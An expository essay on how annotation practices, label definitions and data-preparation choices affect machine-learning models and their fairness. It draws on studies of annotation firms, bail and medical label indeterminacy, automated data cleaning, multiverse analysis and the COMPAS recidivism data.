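Workers at annotation firms usually have no part in choosing the labels they apply. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) reports on several weeks of fieldwork at firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia and on 24 interviews. One client of the Sofia firm wanted labelled faces for a facial recognition model for mobile phones. Its emailed instructions allowed two sexes, classed a woman as an "old woman" from the age of 65, and offered seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Nearly all the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, whom the list does not obviously cover. The annotator managing the project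 said that nobody had asked him about it. When the interviewer asked how he could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said that everything was clear.

Staff at both firms defined quality as doing what the client expects. A client of the Buenos Aires firm once asked the annotators to devise their own categories for vehicles at a petrol station. They debated whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed a separate category, but they were mostly trying to guess what the client would want rather than using their own judgment.

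*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) shares some of this fieldwork, so it is not fully independent evidence, but it also covers workers on online platforms in Venezuela and analyzes 210 instruction documents. Workers usually choose from a drop-down menu of the client's categories and cannot add their own. One task offered "male", "female" and "other" for each face, and "other" meant that the box contained no face. A Venezuelan worker said that a client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently. In their instructions, some clients threaten workers with bans and loss of pay for inaccurate answers, and the client decides what is accurate. The platform workers earned about $20 a week on average, often with no other work available, so few could risk insisting on their own reading. High agreement between annotators may therefore show only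 that they obeyed the same rule.

Common rules keep labels consistent, and annotators at both firms said that clear instructions made their work easier. Miceli and colleagues do not consider standardisation harmful in itself, but they object that decisions pass through layers of annotators, reviewers, managers and clients, and that nobody records who decided what or by which criteria. The Argentine firm in *The Data-Production Dispositif* is a partial exception, because it logs the changes that clients make to their instructions. It keeps the log as "insurance", to prove in a dispute that it did as it was told. Such a log could help an auditor, though the firm has no need to record why the client wanted the change.

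More recent work suggests that little has improved. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) traces 17 data-work firms across 43 countries. The firms serve mostly North American and European clients, and industry secrecy has kept the supply chain opaque. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) reports that annotators still generally have little control over the process and see data without its context. It tries out participatory workshops as an alternative.

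At least one developer now discloses less about its annotators than it used to. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish, notes that a 2022 paper from Anthropic gave its annotators' country, race, age and education. All were in the United States and 68% were White. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company says in general terms that it works with several data-work platforms and lists the kinds of tasks they handle.

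### A table that others reuse

People who download a dataset may have no contact with anyone who made the choices behind it. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, read a random sample of 200 papers from 2013 to 2018 that applied machine learning in fields from medicine to linguistics. Of the 103 papers that appeared to rely on human labels, 58 took all their labels from an existing dataset. Researchers who reuse labels can reasonably expect readers to look up the original source, so Geiger and colleagues applied their detailed questions only to the 45 papers that seemed to have produced new labels.

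| Information about the labelling | Papers that do not give it (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Who did the labelling | 19 (42%) |
| What instructions they had | 22 (49%) |
| Whether several people labelled each item | 31 (69%) |
| How the labellers were trained | 38 (84%) |
| A link to the labelled data | 40 (89%) |

A paper may describe work by well-trained people without mentioning their training, so these figures measure what was reported, not how carefully the work was done. The sample is also small, and reading papers for such details is itself a labelling task. On average, the team's readers all gave the same first answer for only 48% of papers. Most disagreements arose because someone had missed a passage, and the team settled them by discussion. Datasheets, which describe how a dataset was made, would fill many of these gaps if people completed them.

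Unrecorded choices can be harder to notice when a dataset is famous, because its name seems like enough of a description. Simson and colleagues checked 262 prediction experiments and found that in half of them, readers had to guess which attributes the model had used or had no way to tell. Some papers used altered versions of a dataset from undocumented sources. Ten of the 22 papers that used the German Credit dataset reported extracting people's sex from a column that lacks the information needed to determine it.

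They also tested whether such differences matter, using records of a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls. Nine papers had prepared this dataset in seven ways, using different versions of the file, treating different attributes as protected (age, job or marital status) and dividing customers into young and old at different ages. Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across the seven, with an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The fairness rankings were almost unrelated, with an average of 0.04. For example, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second-least fair under another.

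Some of that disagreement is expected, since a model can treat old and young customers alike but not married and single ones. The seven versions also differ in several ways at once, so the result does not show how much any single choice contributed.

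## Experiments that change one preparation step and retrain the model

To isolate the effect of one preparation choice, researchers prepare two versions of the same records that differ only in that choice, train a model on each and compare the models. If everything else is equal, any difference beyond chance comes from that choice. Training usually involves some randomness, so researchers repeat it on different samples or from different random starting points.

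Even people with technical training are bad at guessing the effect of a preparation step, though guessing would take less work than retraining the model. Black and colleagues asked 37 students who had all taken a machine-learning course to name a harm that a model might cause and trace it to a choice made in building the model. One group blamed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities on its race column, whose only categories were White, Black and Other. Black and colleagues saw no plausible way for this to cause the harm. Another group, asked about lending, blamed the "biases of developers".

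### Asking about facts or about rules

Suppose a landlord wants a model to find photos of dogs that break a building's pet code, which bans large dogs. Annotators could say whether each dog is large, and a program could then apply the ban. Or they could read the code and say whether each dog breaks it. The first method looks more objective, and another landlord with a different code could reuse its labels. Since the ban depends only on size, both methods should give the same answers.

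Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that they do not. The researchers invented four simple codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or comments and recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them. In the descriptive condition, 20 workers per item said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, another 20 workers per item read the code, said whether the item broke it and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

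The descriptive labels were harsher under all four codes. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals that workers found hard to agree on, the figure was 63%. For 11 of the 12 features, workers were less likely to report the feature when they were also judging a violation.

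Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition that asked about the features but also explained the setting, and the labels still differed from the normative ones under all four codes. This condition tested whether the labels had differed because workers who had read the code knew more about the situation. For example, an outfit that seems to show a lot of skin at an office may look unremarkable at a party. Asking for the features before the verdict made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it broke it.

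The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them on new items with normative labels. Under every code, the models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as models trained with 20% to 40% of the labels corrupted, or with 50% to 95% of the data removed. For forum comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while replacing a small language model with a larger one improved it by about 2%. Results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs.

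Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging a violation worry more about false positives, because a wrong verdict may hurt someone while a wrong description is only inaccurate. This is the argument from inductive risk again. A worker who is 60% sure that a meal is high in sugar will tick the box if both errors are equally bad. If a false positive is twice as bad as a false negative, the threshold rises to about 67% and the worker will leave the box unticked. The experiment did not measure how bad workers thought each error was, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis also fits "high in sugar" better than "large", since two people can know a dog's exact weight and still disagree about whether it is large.

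The accuracy figures depend on taking the normative labels as correct. The models trained on normative labels would presumably have looked too lenient if they had been tested against the descriptive labels. Balagopalan and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that such systems are meant to reproduce human judgment, but they also call it an open question whether a good judge should settle the facts first and then apply the rule. A landlord who wants the ban applied to the letter could accept all the study's figures and still prefer the descriptive labels.

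Prejudice is unlikely to explain this gap, which was largest for meals and dogs. Someone might still prefer descriptive labels in the reasonable hope that they leave less room for prejudice.

The codes were invented and nothing depended on the answers, so the gap may differ in size for real decisions, but its direction seems likely to be the same. Most annotators would say that Ms Doyle reported her new hours more than a month late, but some of them would probably give her the benefit of the doubt if asked whether she broke a rule against deliberate misreporting. An agency that used the answers about lateness as judgments about whether she broke the rule would train a harsher model than its annotators intended.

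### Defendants whose outcome nobody could observe

In the pet study, researchers could ask more people about the same dog, but some labels can't be settled by asking more people. In the United States, a judge may release a defendant on bail before trial, often in exchange for money that the defendant loses by failing to come to court. Developers have built models to estimate the chance that a defendant will fail to appear. A defendant in jail nearly always appears, because guards bring them. The court file records an appearance, but the label is indeterminate because nobody knows whether the defendant would have appeared if released.

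Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear, compared with 0.01% of those denied bail, who mostly missed court because of rare events such as escape or death. They compared five ways of treating the indeterminate cases.

An invented county with 100 defendants shows how much these treatments can differ. Fifty defendants have no criminal record, and the judge releases 45 of them. The other fifty have a record, and the judge releases 15 of them. In each group, 3 of the released defendants fail to appear. The 40 defendants in jail all come to court.

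| Treatment | What happens to the 40 jailed defendants | Assumption | Failure rate in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | They stay in the data as "appeared" | They would have appeared if released | 6% |
| Detention as failure | Their label becomes "failed to appear" | They would have failed to appear if released | 46% |
| Observed only | The team drops them | The judge in effect jailed people at random | 10% |
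| Observed, reweighted | The team drops them and gives more weight to released defendants of the kind judges usually jail | Everyone had some chance of release, and the data include everything that influenced it | 13.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | Each takes a label based on similar released defendants | The measure of similarity is a good one | Depends on the measure |

For the reweighted figure, the team counts each released defendant as 1 divided by the chance of release, which is 45/50, or 0.9, for defendants without a record and 15/50, or 0.3, for those with one. The six failures then count as 3/0.9 + 3/0.3 = 13.3 out of 100. The result is wrong if the judge also considered something missing from the file, such as the defendant's behavior in court.

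Steging and Zbiegień trained three common types of model under each treatment: logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes, and random forest and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. They repeated the training on up to 25 balanced samples, for 348 models in all.

All the models performed about equally poorly on released defendants, whose outcomes are known, so performance gave little reason to prefer any treatment. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect, every combination of treatment and model type averaged between 9.8 and 11.5. But their predictions were quite different, and changing the treatment generally shifted the predicted probabilities more than changing the type of model did. The treatment also affected which attributes the XGBoost models relied on. The leading offence and the type of attorney were among the top three under all five treatments,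 but twelve other attributes reached the top fifteen under some treatments and not others.

Reweighting was an exception because it produced almost the same predictions as dropping the indeterminate cases, even though it makes different assumptions and changes the failure rate by a third in the invented county. A choice that looks important in theory may make almost no difference in a particular dataset.

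The legal part of the paper considers what each treatment implies about justice. Keeping the labels as they are treats an appearance under guard as voluntary, so jailing someone before trial seems to produce the good behaviour that justifies it. Changing the labels to failures assumes that judges were right about everyone they jailed. A model trained this way could recommend jail for similar people, and their cases would then become further evidence that such people fail to appear. Dropping the cases leaves the judges' past discretion unexamined, although it looks more neutral. The two statistical methods rely on assumptions that nobody can fully check. They also make a label hard to challenge, because defendants cannot prove what they would have done if released.

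Steging and Zbiegień do not say which treatment is right, and their experiment could not have determined this. They consider the first two questionable for prediction but suggest that these could serve as lower and upper bounds, which seems the best use for them. If a defendant's predicted risk is low under both, the court has less reason to worry about the indeterminate cases. If it's low under one and high under the other, the judge ought to know that the prediction depends mainly on an assumption about people in jail.

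Even deciding which labels are indeterminate took some judgment. Steging and Zbiegień include the labels of defendants whom a judge offered bail but who had not paid it in full, because most of them stayed in jail and 99.3% appeared in court. One could object that the judge did grant these people bail. People who cannot afford bail make up about a third of those in pretrial detention in the United States, so the question affects many defendants.

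The study compares predicted probabilities, not court decisions. Judges also consider public safety and see reports that are missing from the dataset. Steging and Zbiegień cite a large field trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained. The treatment of indeterminate labels could therefore change a defendant's score considerably without changing whether the judge detains them.

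The same pattern appears in medicine. When doctors withdraw life support from a patient after a cardiac arrest, nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) trained models under different assumptions about such patients. The models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes but gave drastically different predictions for the others. A hospital that chose a model by its test results would not notice this disagreement, which concerns exactly the patients for whom a prediction could influence the decision to continue treatment.

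A later study of the same medical problem, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), tests ten ways of handling the uncertain labels, some of which use experts' estimates of what would have happened to the patient. It presents them as a range of plausible assumptions and does not try to identify the best one. Expert estimates are probably better than a blanket rule, but they can't be checked against real outcomes.

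In an earlier study, *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025), Steging and Zbiegień applied nine treatments to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that a higher panel might have overturned. They combined the treatments with seven balanced samples to make 63 training datasets for a language model. The choice of treatment also changed this model's predictions, including those for individual cases.

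### Automated repair of errors

Indeterminate labels are an obvious problem once someone points them out. Cleaning seems more routine, and companies that retrain their models every night often leave it to software. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, tested how common repairs affect fairness. They used five public datasets on income, credit and heart disease, three types of model and three kinds of repair:

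- For missing values, the software filled the blank with the column's average or most common value, or with a constant that marks it as blank.
- For outliers, it replaced extreme numbers with a typical one.
- For suspected label errors, it flipped any label that looked implausible given the rest of the record.

Researchers trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, model, error and repair, and compared them with models trained on the unrepaired data. The experiment involved 26,400 models.

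Most repairs had no statistically significant effect on fairness, and the rest worsened it more often than they improved it. Filling in missing values worsened fairness in 23.6% of the comparisons and improved it in 17.1%. For outliers the figures were 19.6% and 8.2%, and for label errors 33.3% and 23.8%.

Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) replace these figures in an extended version of the paper, which reports a bug in the benchmark software they had built on. The bug sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. They fixed it, made some other changes and ran the whole experiment twice to check that the results matched. Several numbers changed a lot. Repairing label errors had improved accuracy in over 90% of comparisons in the 2023 results, but the 2024 figure is a little over 60%. The general conclusion still holds, but the new results also show that it depends heavily on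 how one defines fairness.

The 2024 version reports three measures. In lending, equal precision means that among the people a model approves, the same share in each group would repay. Equal recall means that among the people who would repay, the model approves the same share in each group. Banks tend to care about precision, because they lose money on bad loans, and customers about recall, because they want the loans they could repay. The third measure asks only whether the model approves the same share of each group. Filling in missing values affected them as follows:

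| Fairness measure | Groups by sex, race or age alone: improved / worsened | Groups by two attributes together: improved / worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal precision | 30.6% / 22.2% | 51.9% / 5.6% |
| Equal recall | 14.8% / 37.0% | 27.8% / 22.2% |
| Equal approval rate | 24.1% / 36.1% | 22.2% / 38.9% |

An analyst who compares recall for men and women would conclude that filling in blanks usually does harm when it has any effect. One who compares precision for white men and Black women would conclude that it helps about half the time and rarely does harm. Both would be reading the results correctly, because the experiment shows how filling in blanks affects each measure, but someone has to decide which measure matters, and that is also a value judgment. The percentages count only how often a change was statistically detectable, not how large it was.

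The other two repairs had equally uneven effects. Replacing outliers made recall less equal in 48.7% of comparisons between single-attribute groups and more equal in 3.7%. It also reduced accuracy in nearly half of all cases, probably because the software flagged many valid records. Flipping suspicious labels made recall more equal in 81% of comparisons but made approval rates less equal in over 75%.

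Label repair is particularly risky for unusual people. The software cannot check labels against the facts, so it flags those that do not fit the general pattern. If most benefits files that resemble Ms Doyle's are labelled "yes", it may change a correct "no" on hers to "yes". The researchers did not change the test labels, so a gain in accuracy means better agreement with the original labels, which nobody had verified.

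Some of these repairs are mistakes by the test proposed earlier, because the agreed facts are enough to show that they are wrong. In one of the census datasets, occupation is blank for people under 18 because the question does not apply to them. Filling the blank with the most common occupation gives a teenager an invented job. Marking it as blank is more accurate, and for columns of categories this method also improved fairness more often than the alternative, in 35 cases compared with 18. An engineer can fix this error using the dataset's documentation, without a theory of justice.

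Most models cannot handle missing values, so even the "unrepaired" training data had to exclude every record that contained one. In four of the six comparisons by sex, race or age, the disadvantaged group had more missing values, so deletion would remove more of its members. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes earlier experiments by Fernando and colleagues in which the gap between groups was smallest among the records with missing values, so deleting those records would have removed the fairest part of the data.

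Guha and colleagues are fairly optimistic about choosing repairs more carefully. They define 60 cases, each a combination of dataset, group, type of error and fairness measure. In 53 of them, at least one repair did not worsen fairness, and in 30 at least one improved it. Only 17 had a repair that improved both fairness and accuracy. Since the best repair varied from case to case, a team would have to test the options on its own data.

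### Varying many choices at once

Changing one step at a time can mislead if the effect of one choice depends on another. A multiverse analysis avoids this by training a model for every combination of options, each called a "universe". Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology, and *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) adapted it to machine learning. The study trained models on US census data to predict which people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 have public health insurance.

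| Decision | Number of options |
|---|---|
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs | 4 |
| Which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data | 5 |
| Whether to rescale numbers | 2 |
| How to sort ages into bands | 4 |
| How to sort incomes into bands | 4 |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 |
| Which type of model to use | 4 |
| How to divide the records into training and test rows | 4 |
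| Where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction | 3 |

The options combine to give 61,440 universes. For each one, Simson and colleagues calculated how much racial groups differ in the share of insured people the model correctly identifies and in the share of uninsured people it wrongly counts as insured. The larger of these two gaps is the unfairness score, which ranges from 0, when the groups have the same error rates, to 1, the worst possible result.

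The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with how well the models predicted (0.15 for one measure of performance and 0.19 for another). Teams whose models predicted equally well could therefore have very different fairness scores. A score of 0 does not guarantee a good model. A model that predicts "uninsured" for everybody has no gap between groups but is useless, like the benefits model that flags no claims. Simson and colleagues warn against simply picking the universe with the best score.

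They then calculated how much of the variation in fairness each decision explained. The split between training and test rows accounted for 37.5% on its own, and the cut-off for 8.1%. The interaction between the two accounted for another 31.3%. For example, a cut-off at the top 10% of scores gave the least fair models when the researchers had balanced the training and test rows by insurance status, but the fairest on average when they had not. Testing that cut-off under only one kind of split would therefore have led to the wrong general conclusion. The results were very similar when the researchers repeated the entire analysis five times with different random starting points.

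None of the other seven decisions explained more than about 0.5% of the overall variation on its own. These include dropping racial groups, removing race as an input and sorting incomes into bands, the choices that critics of data preparation usually worry about. The result is evidence against the view that every preparation choice has large effects, but it comes from a single dataset, and Simson and colleagues do not generalise from it. A decision can also greatly affect a small group while explaining little of the overall variation.

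The split may matter partly because of how the score is calculated. The score is the largest gap between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group makes up about 0.01% of the training data. A few people can push the error rate of a group that small to 0 or 1, and the split determines which of them are in the test rows. If this is the reason, some of the spread reflects unstable measurement more than differences in how the models treat people.

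In a second experiment, Simson and colleagues evaluated each finished model in 28 ways without changing the model, for instance by merging all the minority groups or by testing only on residents of Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the difference between the best and worst score was at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 under the original method and a perfect 0 under another. A company could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable evaluation method, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

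The results of a multiverse analysis also depend on which options are included. Simson and colleagues included dropping minority groups because other researchers do it, although they strongly discourage the practice. Someone who considers it unreasonable would leave it out and get a different multiverse. A person therefore has to judge which options are reasonable before the analysis starts.

These experiments don't always require training a model for every universe. A random 1% of the universes, or about 600 models, was enough to identify the most important decisions almost as well as the full set. A thorough search can still be too slow for a company that keeps changing its product. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the American lender Upstart that began in 2020, after the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, raised concerns about the lender's use of applicants' education.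 The investigators varied one step, the choice of input columns, and built a model for each of several combinations. They found a less discriminatory model that predicted somewhat less well, but by then Upstart had already updated its own.

*Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) describes a study that asked people without technical training to choose among options for building a model. Their choices generally led to models that were fair and performed well, and were particularly effective at keeping whole groups from being removed from the data.

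## Reanalyses of recidivism data

American judges and prison officials consult tools that predict recidivism when they decide on bail, sentences and early release. Journalists and government agencies have published some of the data used to build or study these tools, so others can check how a team prepared the records and prepare them differently.

### What counts as reoffending

No register lists every crime a person commits, so the builders of a tool have to pick an event that leaves a record. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, describes the options. The event can be an arrest, a formal charge, a conviction or a return to prison, and it can cover all offences or only some of them. It can also include technical violations, which are breaches of parole or probation conditions such as missing a meeting with a probation officer. The builders must then decide how many years to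 watch for it. Four of the tools Eaglin examined made these choices:

| Tool | Event that counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| VRAG, from Canada | A new charge for a violent offence | 5 years |
| ORAS, from Ohio | An arrest for a new crime | 1 year |
| COMPAS, a commercial tool | Any arrest, however minor the crime | About 2 years |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing tool | A rearrest, or a return to prison for a technical violation | 3 years |

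Suppose the police arrest a man for shoplifting eighteen months after his release, and the prosecutor drops the case. COMPAS and the Pennsylvania tool would count him as a recidivist. ORAS would not, because the arrest came too late, and neither would VRAG, because shoplifting is not violent. States differ on how far judges may consider dropped charges and acquittals at sentencing. A tool trained on arrests can let them affect the sentence anyway, because its score counts every arrest as a crime.

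Some developers explained their choice. The ORAS team also collected data on convictions, probation violations and breaches of prison rules, but chose arrest largely because waiting for later stages of a case would have lengthened the study. VRAG's developers preferred charges to convictions because they thought charges involved less measurement error. Eaglin found no explanation from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission or from the company behind COMPAS.

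Even with a narrow definition, annotators have to make judgments. Some of the people in VRAG's data were in institutions during the study, so research assistants judged whether each violent act there would have led to charges outside. Cleaning the records also takes judgment. Eaglin imagines a report on a 27-year-old who has just completed a 100-year sentence for armed robbery. The sentence length is obviously wrong, but one researcher might change it to ten years, another might change it to one year, and a third might remove the person from the data.

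The US government publishes much fuller information about its own tool, PATTERN. The Federal Bureau of Prisons uses PATTERN under the First Step Act, a 2018 law meant to reduce reoffending. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) follows 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. "General" recidivism means any rearrest or return to federal custody. It includes drunk driving but no other traffic offences. "Violent" recidivism means a rearrest for an act of violence.

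| | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| General recidivism | 27.0% | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Violent recidivism | 7.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% |

All six figures describe the same people, so someone could quote 44.8% to argue that released prisoners are dangerous or 7.1% to argue that they are not.

The choice between the two outcomes also reverses a racial gap. Black men were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to have a general recidivism event than white men with the same general score, so the tool overpredicts their risk relative to white men. They were about 4.9 points more likely to be rearrested than white men with the same violent score, so that score underpredicts their relative risk. The gaps for women were in the same directions, at 7.9 and 1.6 points. These comparisons measure error against official outcomes, so they cannot show which group's actual reoffending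 the tool mispredicts.

Eligible prisoners can earn ten days of credit towards early release or transfer for every 30 days, and those whose scores keep them in the lower risk levels earn five more. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before they can use their credits.

Technical violations can make up a large part of a recidivism count. In *New Data From BOP Reveals Technical Violations Account for Nearly a Third*, Nott reports on figures from late 2023 for people released under the First Step Act. Excluding technical violations would have lowered that count by nearly a third without any change in people's behavior.

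The version of PATTERN that the federal government introduced in May 2022 is still the latest, and it still counts any arrest or return to custody as recidivism, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The Bureau of Prisons announced in 2023 that it was working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on new convictions. A year later, the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be ready.

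### Label bias in rearrest

If the police arrest only people who have reoffended, the chance of rearrest is

P(rearrest) = P(reoffence) × P(arrest given reoffence).

Two hypothetical people, Ash and Birch, each have a 30% chance of reoffending. Ash lives in a district where the police arrest 50% of offenders, and Birch lives in one where they arrest 25%. Ash's chance of rearrest is 0.30 × 0.50 = 15%, and Birch's is 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will score Ash twice as high, though the two are equally likely to reoffend. Training the model on more rearrest data would not correct this error, and testing it on such data would not reveal it.

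The formula leaves out mistaken arrests. If the police also arrest 2% of the people who do not reoffend, Ash's figure rises by 0.70 × 0.02, or 1.4 percentage points, to 16.4%. The formula also treats reoffending as a single event. If Ash and Birch each commit five offences, and each offence carries an independent risk of arrest, Ash has a 97% chance of at least one arrest (1 − 0.5⁵) and Birch a 76% chance (1 − 0.75⁵), a far smaller gap than two to one. Rearrest is therefore a better proxy for persistent offending than for a single offence.

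Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel have argued that when the label is biased, adding an input that helps a model predict the label can make its scores worse. The same arithmetic shows how. Suppose Birch's chance of reoffending is really 36%, and the two files differ only in the district. A model without the district as an input gives both people the same score. Adding the district changes the scores to 15% for Ash and 0.36 × 0.25 = 9% for Birch. The model then predicts rearrest better, but it ranks Birch, who is more likely to reoffend, as the safer of the two.

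If Birch's chance of reoffending were 20%, including the district would have helped, because scores of 15% and 5% at least put the two people in the right order. So whether to include the district depends on how it relates to crime, and the team cannot learn that from arrests alone.

### Arrests for violent crime

Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where officers have a lot of choice about whom to stop. Researchers have therefore often tested risk tools on arrests for violence instead. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual defence of this practice. The racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested. Several studies have found that the police arrest Black violent offenders at lower rates than White ones,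 which makes it hard to blame biased arrests for the number of Black people arrested. Officers also have less discretion when the crime is violent.

Fogliato and colleagues examined whether Black and White offenders are equally likely to be arrested, using incident reports that police agencies in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White, which left about 3.5 million incidents, including 2.7 million simple assaults. For each type of crime, they compared the share of incidents that led to an arrest when the offender was Black with the share when the offender was White. They then fitted a regression that adjusted for circumstances such as injuries, weapons and whether the victim knew the offender.

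Within the same state, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and forcible rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates. Most of that difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where a larger share of violent offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police departments may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, or that residents with long experience of discrimination may be less willing to help the police.

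The regression did not reliably estimate the effect of race. When the researchers gave more weight to some kinds of incident than to others, the association between race and arrest changed in strength and sometimes in direction. In a correctly specified model, it should hardly have changed. Earlier work they cite has a similar problem. Lantz and Wenger found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in arrest, but that when Black and White people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

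The study covers only crimes that the police knew about, in states that may not be typical. Even so, its comparison by race is a reason not to assume that arrest records always exaggerate offending by Black people. They may exaggerate it for drug offences and understate it for assaults. If a tool counts "any arrest", the direction of its label bias will depend on the mix of offences. Arrest rates also varied a great deal by place and type of offence. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools may severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders.

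### ProPublica's COMPAS dataset

Northpointe, now called equivant, developed COMPAS, which rates a defendant's risk from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants and published its data. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the journalists prepared the data.

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched scores to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. If it found no charge within 30 days of a score, it removed the case. It defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, and arrests for missing a court hearing.

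ProPublica treated medium scores (5 to 7) and high scores (8 to 10) as "higher risk". Among people who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe defended the tool using a different measure, how often a given rating turns out to be right. By ProPublica's figures, among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

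A tool generally cannot satisfy both sides when rearrest rates differ. Suppose the police rearrest 50 of 100 people in Northtown and 25 of 100 in Southtown. In each town, a tool flags 60% of the people who are later rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. It flags 50 people in Northtown, including 20 of the 50 who are not rearrested, so its false positive rate there is 40%. It flags 25 people in Southtown, including 10 of the 75 who are not rearrested, for a rate of 13%. If the towns differ only because Northtown's police catch more offenders, none of these figures measures the tool's errors about reoffending.

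Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the file by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It correctly removed such people if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. The file therefore contains 998 people scored after that date, and every one of them is a recidivist. Barenstein removed them and repeated the calculations:

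| | ProPublica's file | Same cut-off for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 3,251 (45.1%) | 2,253 (36.2%) |
| False positive rate | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Higher-risk scores followed by rearrest | 61% | 52% |
| Low scores not followed by rearrest | 69% | 76% |

The false positive rate could not change, because it depends only on the 3,963 people without a new arrest, all of whom stayed in the file. The false negative rate hardly changed, because 62% of the 998 removed recidivists had a higher-risk score, compared with 63% of the other recidivists. ProPublica's main finding about race still holds for the same reasons. The correction lowered Northpointe's preferred figures, however. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, only 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants went on to a new arrest. Northpointe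 had used the same files in its reply to ProPublica without noticing the problem.

A model trained on the uncorrected file would learn an average risk of 45% instead of the correct 36%. If the team also gave it the date of each score, the model could learn that everyone scored after April 2014 reoffends. It would then appear to predict very well in testing but be useless in court. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found that 81 of the research articles they surveyed used the COMPAS data, making it the second most used dataset. They warn that ProPublica's cleaning is not enough and that there is no standard way to do the rest, which makes results hard to compare.

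The uneven cut-off is a mistake by the test proposed earlier. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica intended it, but anyone who wants a two-year rate needs to follow everybody for two years, whatever they think of judges or the police. ProPublica could also have kept the later cases by counting each person only for the days observed, as it did in another part of its analysis.

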